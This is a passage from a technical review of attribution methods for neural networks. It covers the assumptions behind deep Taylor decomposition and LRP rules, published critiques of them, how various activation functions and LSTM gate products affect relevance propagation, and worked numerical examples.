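| Shrink all inputs (epsilon rule with ε = 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2, 2, −1 |
| Raise only the third input | (1, 2, 4) | 0, 0, 3 |

All four roots are non-negative, and each set of relevances adds up to 3. The shortest path gives positive relevance to an input that lowers the output, and the last path gives that input all the relevance. Choosing the nearest permitted root would not lead to the z-plus rule either, because the root on the shortest path is permitted here and is closer to the input (at a distance of 1.22, against 1.68). Montavon and colleagues restricted the search to a particular path because it makes a root easy to find,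 which is a sensible practical reason but is unrelated to what the unit computes.

### Repeating the step in deeper layers

In a deeper network, a unit's relevance no longer equals its output, so the one-layer derivation doesn't apply directly. Montavon and colleagues therefore approximate each unit's relevance with a relevance model, a simple function that they can expand in a Taylor series. They tried one version that requires training and one that doesn't, and the heatmaps were of similar quality on handwritten digits. For large photo classifiers, they used the training-free version.

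Montavon and colleagues explain the training-free version most clearly in their 2017 tutorial. Suppose that a unit's relevance is its output times a positive constant, R_k = a_k·c_k. Multiplying a ReLU's output by a positive constant is the same as multiplying its weights and bias by that constant, so R_k is itself the output of a ReLU:

```
R_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·(w_jk·c_k) + b_k·c_k)
```

The z-plus derivation applies to this new unit, and the constant cancels when we compute the shares. After the step, the relevance of a lower unit again has the form R_j = a_j·c_j, with

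```
c_j = Σ_k  w_jk⁺ / (Σ_i a_i·w_ik⁺) · R_k
```

If c_j is also positive and roughly constant, the same step applies one layer down. c_j is positive because everything in its formula is positive. The tutorial argues that it is roughly constant because a_j affects it only through two nested sums, which dilute a_j's influence.

We can check this on the unit above, where the factor for the first input is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Doubling the first input raises the factor only to 1.67, but raising the third input from 1 to 3 lowers the unit's output to 1 and the factor to 0.5. In this small example, the factor changes little with its own input but a lot with an inhibiting one. A unit with hundreds of inputs would depend less on any one of them.

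The same technique is still in use. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) treats two complicated factors of a relevance as locally constant so that the rest is linear in the input, then chooses a reference point on a line segment.

Repeating the z-plus step has an advantage over gradient × input, which the tutorial demonstrates with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two non-negative inputs:

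```
h_1 = max(0, x_1 − x_2)
h_2 = max(0, x_2 − x_1)
h_3 = max(0, x_1 + x_2)
y   = (h_1 + h_2 + h_3) / 2
```

Gradient × input gives 1.01 and 0 at (1.01, 1), and 0 and 1.01 at (1, 1.01), so a tiny change in the input moves all the credit from the first variable to the second. Deep Taylor decomposition gives 0.51 and 0.50 at the first point and the reverse at the second, so its explanation changes as smoothly as the output.

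The drawback of this smoothness is that deep Taylor decomposition can credit an input that makes no difference to the output. At (2, 1), it assigns 1.5 to x_1 and 0.5 to x_2, although setting x_2 to zero would leave the output at 2. In the network, x_2 raises the third ReLU and lowers the first by the same amount, so its effects cancel. The z-plus rule keeps only the positive effect, so x_2 gets a quarter of the credit.

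### The assumptions and what each one supports

| Assumption | Step that relies on it |
|---|---|
| Each unit has a root, and the search path reaches it within the permitted inputs | The constant term of the expansion vanishes, so the inputs share the whole relevance |
| The function is linear between the root and the actual input | There is no remainder, so relevance is conserved |
| Activations are zero or positive | The z-plus path ends with the unit switched off, and no share is negative |
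| Biases are zero or negative | The unit has no output left once the inputs with positive weights are gone |
| Relevance is activation times a positive, roughly constant factor | The relevance of a deeper unit behaves like a ReLU, so the step can start again |

A sigmoid is never zero and a tanh activation can be negative, so neither meets the whole list.

Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet this assumption either, because training usually produces some positive biases. Suppose the unit above had a bias of +2. Its output would be 5, and would still be 1 after the first two inputs had shrunk to zero, so the path would contain no root. The z-plus formula would assign all 5 to the first two inputs, although together they contribute only 4.

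Montavon and colleagues trained their small digit networks with biases held at or below zero. For the two large photo classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, they used existing networks, skipped the normalisation layers (which rescale activations) in the backward pass, and treated each positive bias as an extra input that can receive relevance. This adds the bias to the denominator of the rule. In our example, the denominator becomes 4 + 2 = 6, so the first two inputs and the bias get 1.67 each. The total is still 5, but a third of it doesn't reach the inputs. The photo classifiers' heatmaps covered a shark's fin and a cat's head, but the evidence that they were correct was mostly that they looked plausible.

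Montavon and colleagues give more cautious advice in their 2017 tutorial. They recommend applying LRP to kinds of model where it has worked before, and forcing biases to be zero or negative during training. That doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

### Why the maps can ignore the class

Sixt and colleagues found a problem with the z-plus rule that arises even when all the conditions hold. The rule multiplies a layer's relevances by a matrix of shares that are all zero or positive, so going down through several layers multiplies several such matrices together. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class can then change only the size of the scores, not their pattern, and rescaling the heatmap removes the difference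 in size.

A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 25% to the other. Compare an explanation that starts with all the relevance on the left unit with one that starts with all of it on the right. After one layer, the left unit has 75% of the relevance in the first case and 25% in the second. After five layers it has 51.6% and 48.4%, and after ten it has 50.05% and 49.95%. The total relevance is conserved at every layer, but by the tenth its distribution barely depends on where it started.

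The theorem assumes that the tables approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. It concerns an infinite product, so a real network can only come close to the result. Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two random sets of relevances at the top of a network and measured how similar their directions had become further down, where 1 means identical. With the z-plus rule, the similarity rose above 0.99 on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, a deeper photo classifier. Even on a network with six layers, the median was above 0.999999. On VGG-16, the maps that explained "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photo were almost identical.

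Convolutional layers slow the process down because each unit passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood. This suggests using the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional ones, a compromise some LRP users had already adopted. On VGG-16, the resulting maps changed with the class, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions, while the details within each region stayed the same.

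Negative shares can prevent the convergence. The commonly used setting α = 2, β = 1 still converged in these tests, however, and settings large enough to avoid convergence produced noisy maps. The epsilon rule did not converge when ε was zero, as expected from its equivalence with gradient × input. Dropping the negative evidence therefore makes deep Taylor heatmaps clean but also insensitive to the class.

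Sixt and colleagues accept that this may not matter for every use. For example, local features may be enough to explain an Alzheimer's diagnosis from a brain scan. They expect the same convergence in recurrent networks, which become long chains of layers when unrolled across time steps, but they did not measure it in those networks.

### Whether the root points are valid

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examine the method's derivation in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They prove that the Taylor expansion is exact only if the root points lie in the same linear region of the ReLU network as the input, and that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge this region.

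The z-plus path guarantees this for a single unit but not for a network. Moving the lower activations to the root of one unit may switch other units on or off in the layers above. If it does, the factor c, which the derivation holds constant, changes along the path.

They tested it on a random network with three layers of ten units and biases that were zero or negative, as the theory requires. For 1,000 inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at each root. The gradients would always match if both points lay in the same region, but every rule they tested produced some mismatches. At some roots, the network's output was even the same as at the original input, so moving there removed nothing that needed explaining. The network was tiny and untrained, so we can learn little from the test about how often this happens in practice, but it does show that the conditions on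 the biases don't guarantee valid roots. Deeper networks can have far more regions, which makes it harder to stay inside one.

Sixt and Landgraf point out that the error in treating the factor as constant has no limit once the root lies in another region, since the gradient there may be completely different. Montavon and colleagues claim only that the factor is approximately constant, but even that requires some limit on the error.

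Sixt and Landgraf next show that if the roots stay fixed while the input moves within its region, the whole procedure reduces to gradient × (input − root). With the root at zero, this is gradient × input, which is awkward for a method intended to be more stable than the gradient. If the roots move with the input, as they do under the z-plus rule, the relevances also depend on how the roots move, and the theory does not restrict this. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots. The table for the single unit shows the same freedom on a small scale, since one permitted root gives all the credit to the only input that lowers the output.

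They also object to the reason for requiring non-positive biases. The requirement was meant to ensure that the origin is a root, but a unit with a negative bias is inactive at the origin and has zero slope there, so an expansion around that point would assign no relevance to anything. This objection is correct but less damaging than the others, because the one-layer rules use the point where the unit is just about to switch off and take the slope from the active side.

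The same paper finds that smooth activation functions introduce higher-order derivatives into the recursion, so replacing ReLU with a smooth function does not easily solve the problem.

### The reply from CLEVR-XAI

The heatmaps could be useful even if the theory is flawed. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* gives the best evidence for this. Its benchmark pairs computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because the scenes are artificial, the researchers know which pixels belong to the object each question is about. They trained a network to answer the questions and measured how much of each heatmap's total fell on that object.

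For simple questions that the network answered correctly, the average shares were:

| Method | Share on the right object |
|---|---|
| LRP with the z-plus rule and a special rule for pixels | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 |

The best-performing setup is the one that deep Taylor decomposition recommends. The epsilon rule, applied in every layer, did very poorly. The z-plus result rose to 0.90 on questions where the network was most confident, as one would hope if the explanation follows the network's reasoning. The researchers replied to Sixt and colleagues that convergence may dominate only in networks with very many layers, and that they could not confirm any harm to the maps in their 12-layer network.

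The researchers picked the best variant of each method using the same simple questions, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. The network also had unconstrained biases, and the researchers did not test a version that meets the deep Taylor conditions, leaving that to future work. The result therefore supports the z-plus rule as a practical tool but doesn't test its derivation.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a similar network, which answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and added a check that the benchmark lacked. For 1,000 cases, they made a z-plus map for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer of the same type, and one for a different question about the same scene. The highlights moved to other objects when the question changed, but didn't visibly change when only the answer did.

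The network encodes the question with an LSTM and attaches the result to every pair of positions in the image before the later layers process them. A new question therefore changes the activations in the forward pass, and objects that match the question produce stronger activations. The z-plus rule divides relevance according to these activations, so it highlights the right object without any information from the layers that choose the answer.

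CLEVR-XAI offers a partial defence, arguing that an image classifier processes the picture in much the same way for every class until its last layer, so similar maps for different classes are to be expected and may even be accurate. This is reasonable if the question is which parts of the picture the network has processed. But the map can't explain why the network answered "metal" and not "rubber", because it would look the same for both. Sixt and Landgraf compared two answers from one trained network without changing its weights, so the objections that Binder and colleagues raised to randomisation tests don't apply here.

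## Which activation functions break relevance propagation, and how?

Sigmoid and tanh units each violate some of the conditions behind the z-plus rule. Epsilon-LRP, which applies the epsilon rule in every layer, does not need these conditions, but it fails on sigmoid units for a different reason. GELU and SiLU, the activation functions in current language models, have only some of these problems.

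### Sigmoid has no root

A sigmoid's output is positive at every finite z, so expanding it around any reference point leaves a constant term that deep Taylor decomposition cannot assign to the inputs. The table shows the expansion of a sigmoid unit with z = 3 and an output of 0.953 around three reference points.

| Reference z | Constant term | First-order term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | −0.297 |
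| −3 | 0.047 | 0.271 | 0.634 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.928 |

A more distant reference point makes the constant term smaller, but the sigmoid is so flat there that the first-order term also shrinks. With the reference point at z = −6, the inputs together receive only about 2% of the output, and nearly all the rest is remainder. That reference point may also be unreachable, because z cannot fall below the bias if the inputs cannot be negative and all the weights are positive.

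The z-plus formula still runs on such a unit and distributes the full 0.953, because its shares always add up to one. This can assign an input far too much relevance. For example, a sigmoid unit with one input of 0.01, a weight of 1 and no bias outputs 0.5025. The formula assigns all of that to the input, although setting the input to zero would lower the output by only 0.0025.

One possible repair uses the identity σ(z) = 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(z/2). We can move the constant 0.5 into the biases of the next layer and use 0.5·tanh(z/2) as the activation function. The network still computes the same function, and each unit now has a root at z = 0. But the units can now have negative outputs, which is also the problem with tanh.

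### Tanh sends negative values upwards

If a unit receives activations of 0.9 and −0.8 from two tanh units, both with a weight of 1, then z = 0.1. The z-plus rule sets negative weights to zero, but there are none here, so it divides each input's contribution by z. A relevance of 1 becomes 9 for the first input and −8 for the second. The scores still sum to 1, so conservation holds, but one is negative and the near-cancellation has inflated both. With activations of 0.9 and −0.9, the rule would divide by zero.

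One can instead set the negative products x_i·w_ij to zero. The products here are 0.9 and −0.8, so the shares become 1 and 0. The two versions agree on a ReLU network, because multiplying a weight by a non-negative activation cannot change the weight's sign. Montavon and colleagues accordingly equate the z-plus rule with the αβ-rule (α = 1, β = 0) only for positive inputs. A test on a ReLU network therefore cannot show which version a program uses.

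There is also a third version, which clips both the weights and the inputs. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) describes the z-plus rule this way. The three versions disagree once activations can be negative:

| Activations | Weights | z | Clip weights | Clip products | Clip both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, −0.8 | 1, 1 | 0.1 | 9, −8 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
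| 0.9, −0.8 | 1, −1 | 1.7 | 1, 0 | 0.53, 0.47 | 1, 0 |
| 0.8, −0.9 | 1, 1 | −0.1 | −8, 9 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the second row, the negative activation passes through a negative weight and raises z by 0.8. Only clipping the products assigns relevance to the activation for this increase.

Clipping the products looks wrong in the third row. The second input makes the upper unit's z negative, but the rule gives all the relevance to the first input, which pushes z up. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) presents a rule that handles this case by generalising the γ-rule, which adds γ times the positive part of each weight and so favours positive contributions. The generalised rule favours products with the same sign as z. With a very large γ, the first input's share in the third row becomes 0 and the second's becomes 1.

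For transformers, clipping products is one option among several. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) says that LRP presumes non-negative activation functions and is incompatible with GELU, then works around this by keeping only the pairs whose product is not negative. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that the epsilon rule, which clips nothing, works well on text. They also derive the rule that clips products and note that it needs no ε to stabilise it, because when the denominator is zero, all the numerators are zero too.

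This keeps the scores finite, but the derivation still doesn't hold. In deeper layers, deep Taylor decomposition assumes that a unit's relevance is its activation times a positive factor. In the second row of the table, an activation of −0.8 receives a relevance of 0.47, so the factor is −0.59.

### Saturation makes the expansion inaccurate

Tanh has a root at zero, but a first-order expansion around it is accurate only near zero. At z = 0.5, the expansion gives 0.5, and the true output is 0.462. At z = 3, it gives 3, about three times the true output of 0.995. Multiplying the input by the slope at z = 3 instead gives 0.030, which is far too low.

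The z-plus formula also hides this error, because it rescales the shares to add up to the unit's relevance. Checking that a heatmap's scores add up to the output therefore cannot detect the error.

Sixt and Landgraf considered whether a smooth function might still help. Softplus, ln(1 + exp(z)), approximates ReLU smoothly but has no linear regions that a root must stay inside, so in principle any reference point is allowed if one includes enough higher-order terms.

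Repeating the expansion causes the problem. The relevance of a lower unit contains the slope of the relevance above it, measured at the root. The root moves with the input, so the next expansion has to differentiate that slope, which introduces a second derivative. Each further layer adds another order, so a network with n layers leads to derivatives of order n. In a ReLU network, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, so these terms disappear.

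Softplus has a second derivative of 0.25 at z = 0. Using ln(1 + exp(t·z))/t with a large t brings it closer to ReLU, but raises the second derivative at zero to t/4, and higher derivatives can grow even faster. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the extra terms arise and say their behavior is unclear. Their result is an obstacle to extending the theory, but it does not show that heatmaps for softplus networks are wrong.

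Softplus also has no root, since it is always positive. Montavon and colleagues mention a shifted version, ln(0.5 + 0.5·exp(t·z))/t, which is zero at z = 0 and, like the shifted sigmoid, negative below its root.

### One formula for several methods

Ancona and colleagues cover four attribution methods with one formula by varying the factor that replaces a unit's slope in the backward pass. Let D_i be the sum over all paths from input i to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and of a factor g(z) for every unit on it. With g(z) = f′(z), D_i is the ordinary derivative. The methods are then:

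```
gradient × input       x_i · D_i             g(z) = f′(z)
epsilon-LRP            x_i · D_i             g(z) = f(z) / z
DeepLIFT               (x_i − x̄_i) · D_i     g(z) = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)
integrated gradients   (x_i − x̄_i) · (average of D_i from x̄ to x),   g(z) = f′(z)
```

Here x̄ is a reference input, often all zeros, and z̄ is the unit's pre-activation for that input. The epsilon-LRP formula assumes that ε is negligible. The framework covers weighted sums and activation functions, but not the products of gates and signals in an LSTM.

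**DeepLIFT** explains the difference between a network's outputs for an input and a reference input. The software runs the network on both and stores each unit's pre-activation, z for the input and z̄ for the reference. In the backward pass, it replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by z − z̄. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* calls this the Rescale rule and defines it for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. If z is very close to z̄, the software uses the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by a tiny number. In a network of weighted sums and activation functions, the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.

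DeepLIFT can assign credit where the gradient is zero. Let h = max(0, 1 − x_1 − x_2) and y = 1 − h, with both inputs equal to 1. The ReLU is inactive, so both gradients are zero, and y stays at 1 if either input alone is set to zero, but it falls to 0 if both are. With both inputs at zero as the reference, DeepLIFT's factor for the ReLU is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5, and each input gets a contribution of 0.5.

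**Integrated gradients** averages the true gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies each input's average by that input's change from its reference value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and proved that its scores also add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the reference, a property called completeness. The method needs many gradient computations (the paper gives a range of 20 to 300), whereas DeepLIFT needs one backward pass.

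Neither method needs a root. For a sigmoid unit, the 0.5 that it outputs at z = 0 belongs to the reference output and nobody has to assign it to an input. The unit with z = 2·x_1 + x_2 and both inputs equal to 1 shows the difference:

| Method | Sigmoid: x_1, x_2 | Total | Tanh: x_1, x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.090, 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.020, 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Epsilon-LRP | 0.635, 0.318 | 0.953 | 0.663, 0.332 | 0.995 |
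| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients (zero reference) | 0.302, 0.151 | 0.453 | 0.663, 0.332 | 0.995 |

Setting both inputs to zero lowers the sigmoid's output by 0.453 and the tanh's by 0.995. These drops match the totals in the last row. The epsilon-LRP total matches the drop only for tanh.

### What dividing by z does

Epsilon-LRP passes the relevance of a unit's output unchanged to its pre-activation, then divides it among the inputs. In the shared formula, this amounts to using f(z)/z as the slope. The table compares f(z)/z with the actual slope.

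| z | Sigmoid: f(z)/z | Sigmoid: slope | Tanh: f(z)/z | Tanh: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 50.2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.01 | −49.8 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −3 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

For tanh, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. It stays between 0 and 1, and at z = 3 it describes the unit's total response much better than the local slope of 0.01 does. This is an advantage over gradient × input on saturated units.

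For a sigmoid, the numerator is about 0.5 near z = 0, while the denominator approaches zero. Changing z from 0.01 to −0.01 hardly affects the unit's output but changes the factor from about 50 to about −50. Only ε limits the factor's size. Two such units in a row could multiply a relevance score by 2,500.

The sign is wrong for every negative z, not just near zero. Take y = 3·σ(2x − 3) with x = 1, so z = −1 and y = 0.807. The input contributes 2 to z and the bias contributes −3. Dividing each contribution by z and multiplying by y gives the input a relevance of −1.61 and the bias 2.42. These sum to y, but raising x from 0 to 1 increases y by 0.665, so the heatmap would show the input as evidence against an output that it supports.

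We can remove the problem by rewriting the sigmoid as a shifted tanh, as above. At z = 0.01, the factor then drops from 50.2 to 0.25, although the network's predictions have not changed. This violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. They point out that the chain rule does not hold in general for the average slopes in LRP and DeepLIFT, so both methods can violate this requirement. In this case, DeepLIFT gives the same answer for both forms because subtracting the reference removes the constant.

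### When the methods coincide

Epsilon-LRP equals gradient × input on ReLU networks. Shrikumar and colleagues state this for all piecewise linear functions, which is slightly too broad, because the function must be a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. For example, a function that equals z between −1 and 1 and is flat outside this range is piecewise linear, but at z = 3 its slope is 0 and f(z)/z is 0.33.

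Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and its activation functions are zero at z = 0. This is true of ReLU and tanh but not of sigmoid or softplus. Biases make the two methods give different scores even on ReLU networks. For example, if a ReLU computes max(0, x − 10) and x is 10.1, the output is 0.1 and DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1. Epsilon-LRP and gradient × input both give x a score of 10.1 and leave −10 for the bias.

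On a linear model, all four methods agree with each other and with occlusion. Ancona and colleagues prove that linear models are also the only ones for which any of these methods correctly predicts the effect of removing every possible group of inputs, because one number per input cannot describe how inputs interact.

### Four activation functions on handwritten digits

To test how much the choice of activation function matters, Ancona and colleagues trained eight networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used two architectures, one with two fully connected hidden layers of 512 units and one with two convolutional layers, and trained each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. All eight networks classified between 97.9% and 99.1% of the test digits correctly, so differences between their attributions do not come from large differences in accuracy.

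Their measure, sensitivity-n, extends occlusion to groups of pixels. They set n randomly chosen pixels to zero and recorded how far the output fell. For each image and each n, they repeated this with 100 random groups and computed the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of the pixels' attributions. They then averaged the correlation over about a thousand images. They varied n from one pixel to about 80% of the image. The background had the value −1 and the pen strokes 1, so setting a pixel to zero made it grey rather than blank.

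Epsilon-LRP matched gradient × input on the ReLU networks, as the theory requires, but failed on the sigmoid and softplus networks, where its scores were concentrated on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspect that units with z near zero are responsible. This fits the factor of 50 above, but they did not test it, for example by removing those units. The reversed sign at negative z could also contribute. Softplus has both the large factors near zero and the reversed sign, with factors of about 70 at z = 0.01 and −69 at z = −0.01.

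Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely on these networks. Occlusion was best for single pixels, which it measures directly, and got worse as the groups grew. On the fully connected tanh network, gradient × input came closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did. This is possible despite the tiny slopes of saturated tanh units because a correlation ignores overall scale. A method whose scores were all ten times too small would get the same correlation, so the test is little help in judging whether the scores are the right size.

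Ancona and colleagues excluded guided backpropagation, because it is specific to ReLU, and deep Taylor decomposition, which assumes that no input counts against the output. Their results contradict that assumption, since removing some pixels raised the output and the signed methods could predict this. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence about epsilon-LRP on sigmoid networks, but none about the z-plus rule.

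### Leaky ReLU, ELU, GELU and SiLU

Many newer functions resemble ReLU for large positive z but do not switch off completely below zero:

- Leaky ReLU is z for positive z and a small multiple of z, such as 0.01·z, for negative z.
- ELU is z for positive z and exp(z) − 1 for negative z.
- GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
- SiLU is z·σ(z).

All four functions are zero at z = 0 and can be negative, so the disagreement over clipping weights or products applies to each. However, dividing by z is safe.

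| Function | f(−3) | f(z)/z at −3 | Slope at −3 | f(z)/z at 3 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | −0.030 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
| ELU | −0.950 | 0.317 | 0.050 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.012 | 0.999 | 1.012 |
| SiLU | −0.142 | 0.047 | −0.088 | 0.953 | 1.088 |

Leaky ReLU is linear on each side of zero and passes through the origin, so epsilon-LRP still equals gradient × input. ELU flattens out at −1, which causes a saturation problem like tanh's, but only for negative z.

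GELU and SiLU dip below zero and then rise back towards it as z becomes more negative, so their slopes are negative at z = −3. Each function is z times a factor, f(z)/z, that lies between 0 and 1. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) writes ReLU in the same form, with a factor of either 0 or 1, and replaces the slopes of all three functions with adjustable, softened versions of these factors. At the paper's standard setting, the factor for SiLU is σ(z), which epsilon-LRP also uses.

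Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, worked out what goes wrong if one uses the ordinary slope of SiLU. They studied Mamba, a type of sequence model that processes text in linear time. If the signal arriving at the unit is R, gradient × input assigns these scores to the unit's output and its pre-activation:

```
score of the output            R · z·σ(z)
score of the pre-activation    R · z·σ(z)  +  R · z²·σ′(z)
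```

The extra term breaks conservation. With R = 1 and z = 3, the output's score is 2.86 but the pre-activation's is 3.26, which is 14% larger. At z = −3, the score changes sign, from −0.14 to 0.26. The proposed remedy is to treat σ(z) as a constant in the backward pass, which makes the unit linear and removes the extra term.

The MambaLRP paper tests conservation by comparing the network's output with the sum of the input scores, using a small Mamba model trained on film reviews and a vision model trained on photos. Gradient × input severely violated conservation. MambaLRP largely restored it, and the paper attributes the remaining gap to biases. Because MambaLRP also changes other parts of the backward pass, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SiLU.

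Arras and colleagues call the same step the identity rule, because relevance passes through the activation function unchanged. They prove that holding f(z)/z constant and computing gradient × input implements this rule. At z = 0, where the fraction is undefined, GELU and SiLU output zero, so there is no relevance to pass on. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 there, so this argument does not apply to it.

Tests on language models support LRP with the identity rule as a practical method. Arras and colleagues asked models to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, then checked whether at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) belonged to the verb's subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, one did in 69% of sentences with LRP and 88% with AttnLRP, a variant that also assigns relevance to the attention weights, compared with 37% for gradient × input and 24% for random scores.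 On GPT2-small, LRP reached 74% and AttnLRP 71%, while gradient × input was slightly below random. The test assumes that a model that chooses the right verb form does so because of the subject.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations without assuming what a good one should look like. The researchers replaced activations inside a model with those from a slightly different prompt, measured the effect on the output, and then tried to predict that effect from a backward pass. For the blocks of GPT-2 Large that contain its GELU units, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.006 using ordinary gradients and 0.956 using LRP rules, including the identity rule.

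In both studies, the LRP methods also differ from the plain gradient in how they treat normalisation layers and attention, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from how they treat the activation function. The identity rule's factor also gives only the average rate of change from z = 0, which can differ in sign from the effect of a small change in z. At z = −3, SiLU's factor is 0.047, but a small increase in z would lower the output.

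Conservation is easy to lose without noticing. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended existing LRP rules to five vision transformers that combine image patches in stages, using plain gradients wherever no rule existed. Relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several-fold. The main cause was the normalisation layers, not the activation functions. The heatmaps still scored well on tests of whether they highlighted the right object, because a map can have its brightest point in the right place even when its scores add up to zero.

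### Functions and assumptions

The table below compares each activation function against the methods' requirements. Deep Taylor decomposition requires a root, a linear response between the root and the input, and non-negative outputs. Epsilon-LRP requires f(z)/z to stay bounded near zero. Guided backpropagation's mask on z requires a unit to be off whenever z is negative, and its mask on the arriving signal requires non-negative outputs. The remaining deep Taylor conditions, on biases and on the relevance factor, depend on the whole network.

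| Function | Root | Linear from root to input | Never negative | f(z)/z bounded near zero | Off for all negative z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | any z ≤ 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | z = 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| ELU | z = 0 | only for positive z | no | yes | no |
| Tanh | z = 0 | no | no | yes | no |
| GELU | z = 0 | no | no | yes | no |
| SiLU | z = 0 | no | no | yes | no |
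| Sigmoid | none | no | yes | no | no |
| Softplus | none | no | yes | no | no |

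## What do the gates of a recurrent network add to the problem?

An LSTM multiplies a sigmoid gate by a signal three times at each step. The epsilon and z-plus rules divide relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, where each input adds its own amount, so they don't cover these products. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.9, the result of 0.45 can't be divided this way, because setting either factor to zero removes all of it.

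Gradient × input counts the product of a gate and a signal twice. The product's derivative with respect to the gate is the signal, and vice versa, so each factor gets the full product, 0.45, as its score, and the total is 0.9. A Taylor expansion around zero undercounts instead. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that two multiplied variables matter only jointly near the origin, so the first-order terms there give both a score of zero.

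### Four rules for a product

Researchers have used four rules to divide a product's relevance between gate and signal.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced the **signal-take-all** rule in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, which extended LRP to an LSTM that rates film reviews. The rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that a gate controls how much information passes but is not itself information. Samek and colleagues compare the gate to a connection weight, which also receives no relevance.

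**The proportional rule** treats the two factors as if they were terms of a sum. Yanzhuo Ding and others proposed it in 2017 for machine translation.

**The half-half rule** gives each factor half of the product's relevance. Arras and colleagues (2019), in their chapter on LSTMs, credit the rule to *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a method for training software agents whose reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward, then spreads the prediction over the individual steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider three ways to do this, including LRP, but prefer to take the difference between successive predictions. Integrated gradients also splits a single product equally if both factors start at zero.

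**The absolute-value rule** is the proportional rule with the signs removed. The 2019 chapter includes it in its comparison and names no earlier source.

With g for the gate's output, s for the signal and R for the relevance of their product, the rules are:

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Gate, signal at g = 0.5, s = 0.9, R = 1 | Gate, signal at g = 0.5, s = −0.49, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
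| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Proportional | R·g/(g + s) | R·s/(g + s) | 0.36, 0.64 | 50, −49 |
| Absolute-value | R·abs(g)/(abs(g) + abs(s)) | R·abs(s)/(abs(g) + abs(s)) | 0.36, 0.64 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| Half-half | R/2 | R/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

All four conserve relevance, so conservation gives no reason to choose one over another.

The last column shows the weakness of the proportional rule, whose denominator can come close to zero because a gate is always positive but a tanh signal can be negative. In experiments on film reviews, Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabilising ε to 0.2 for this rule, compared with 0.001 for the others.

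Taking absolute values removes the near-cancellation, but the shares still depend on the size of the signal. If a forget gate of 0.95 scales a memory of 10, the gate gets about 9% of the relevance. If the memory is 0.1, the gate gets about 90%, even though it keeps 95% of the stored value in both cases.

Sources also differ on which numbers go into the formula. Samek and colleagues use the outputs of the gate and signal, as in the table. The 2019 chapter writes the formula with z, its symbol for pre-activations, though this may just be left over from the 2017 paper, where z stood for outputs. The difference matters to anyone who implements the rule. With a gate pre-activation of 0 and a signal pre-activation of 3, the gate gets a third of the relevance if we use outputs and none if we use pre-activations.

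### One step with signal-take-all

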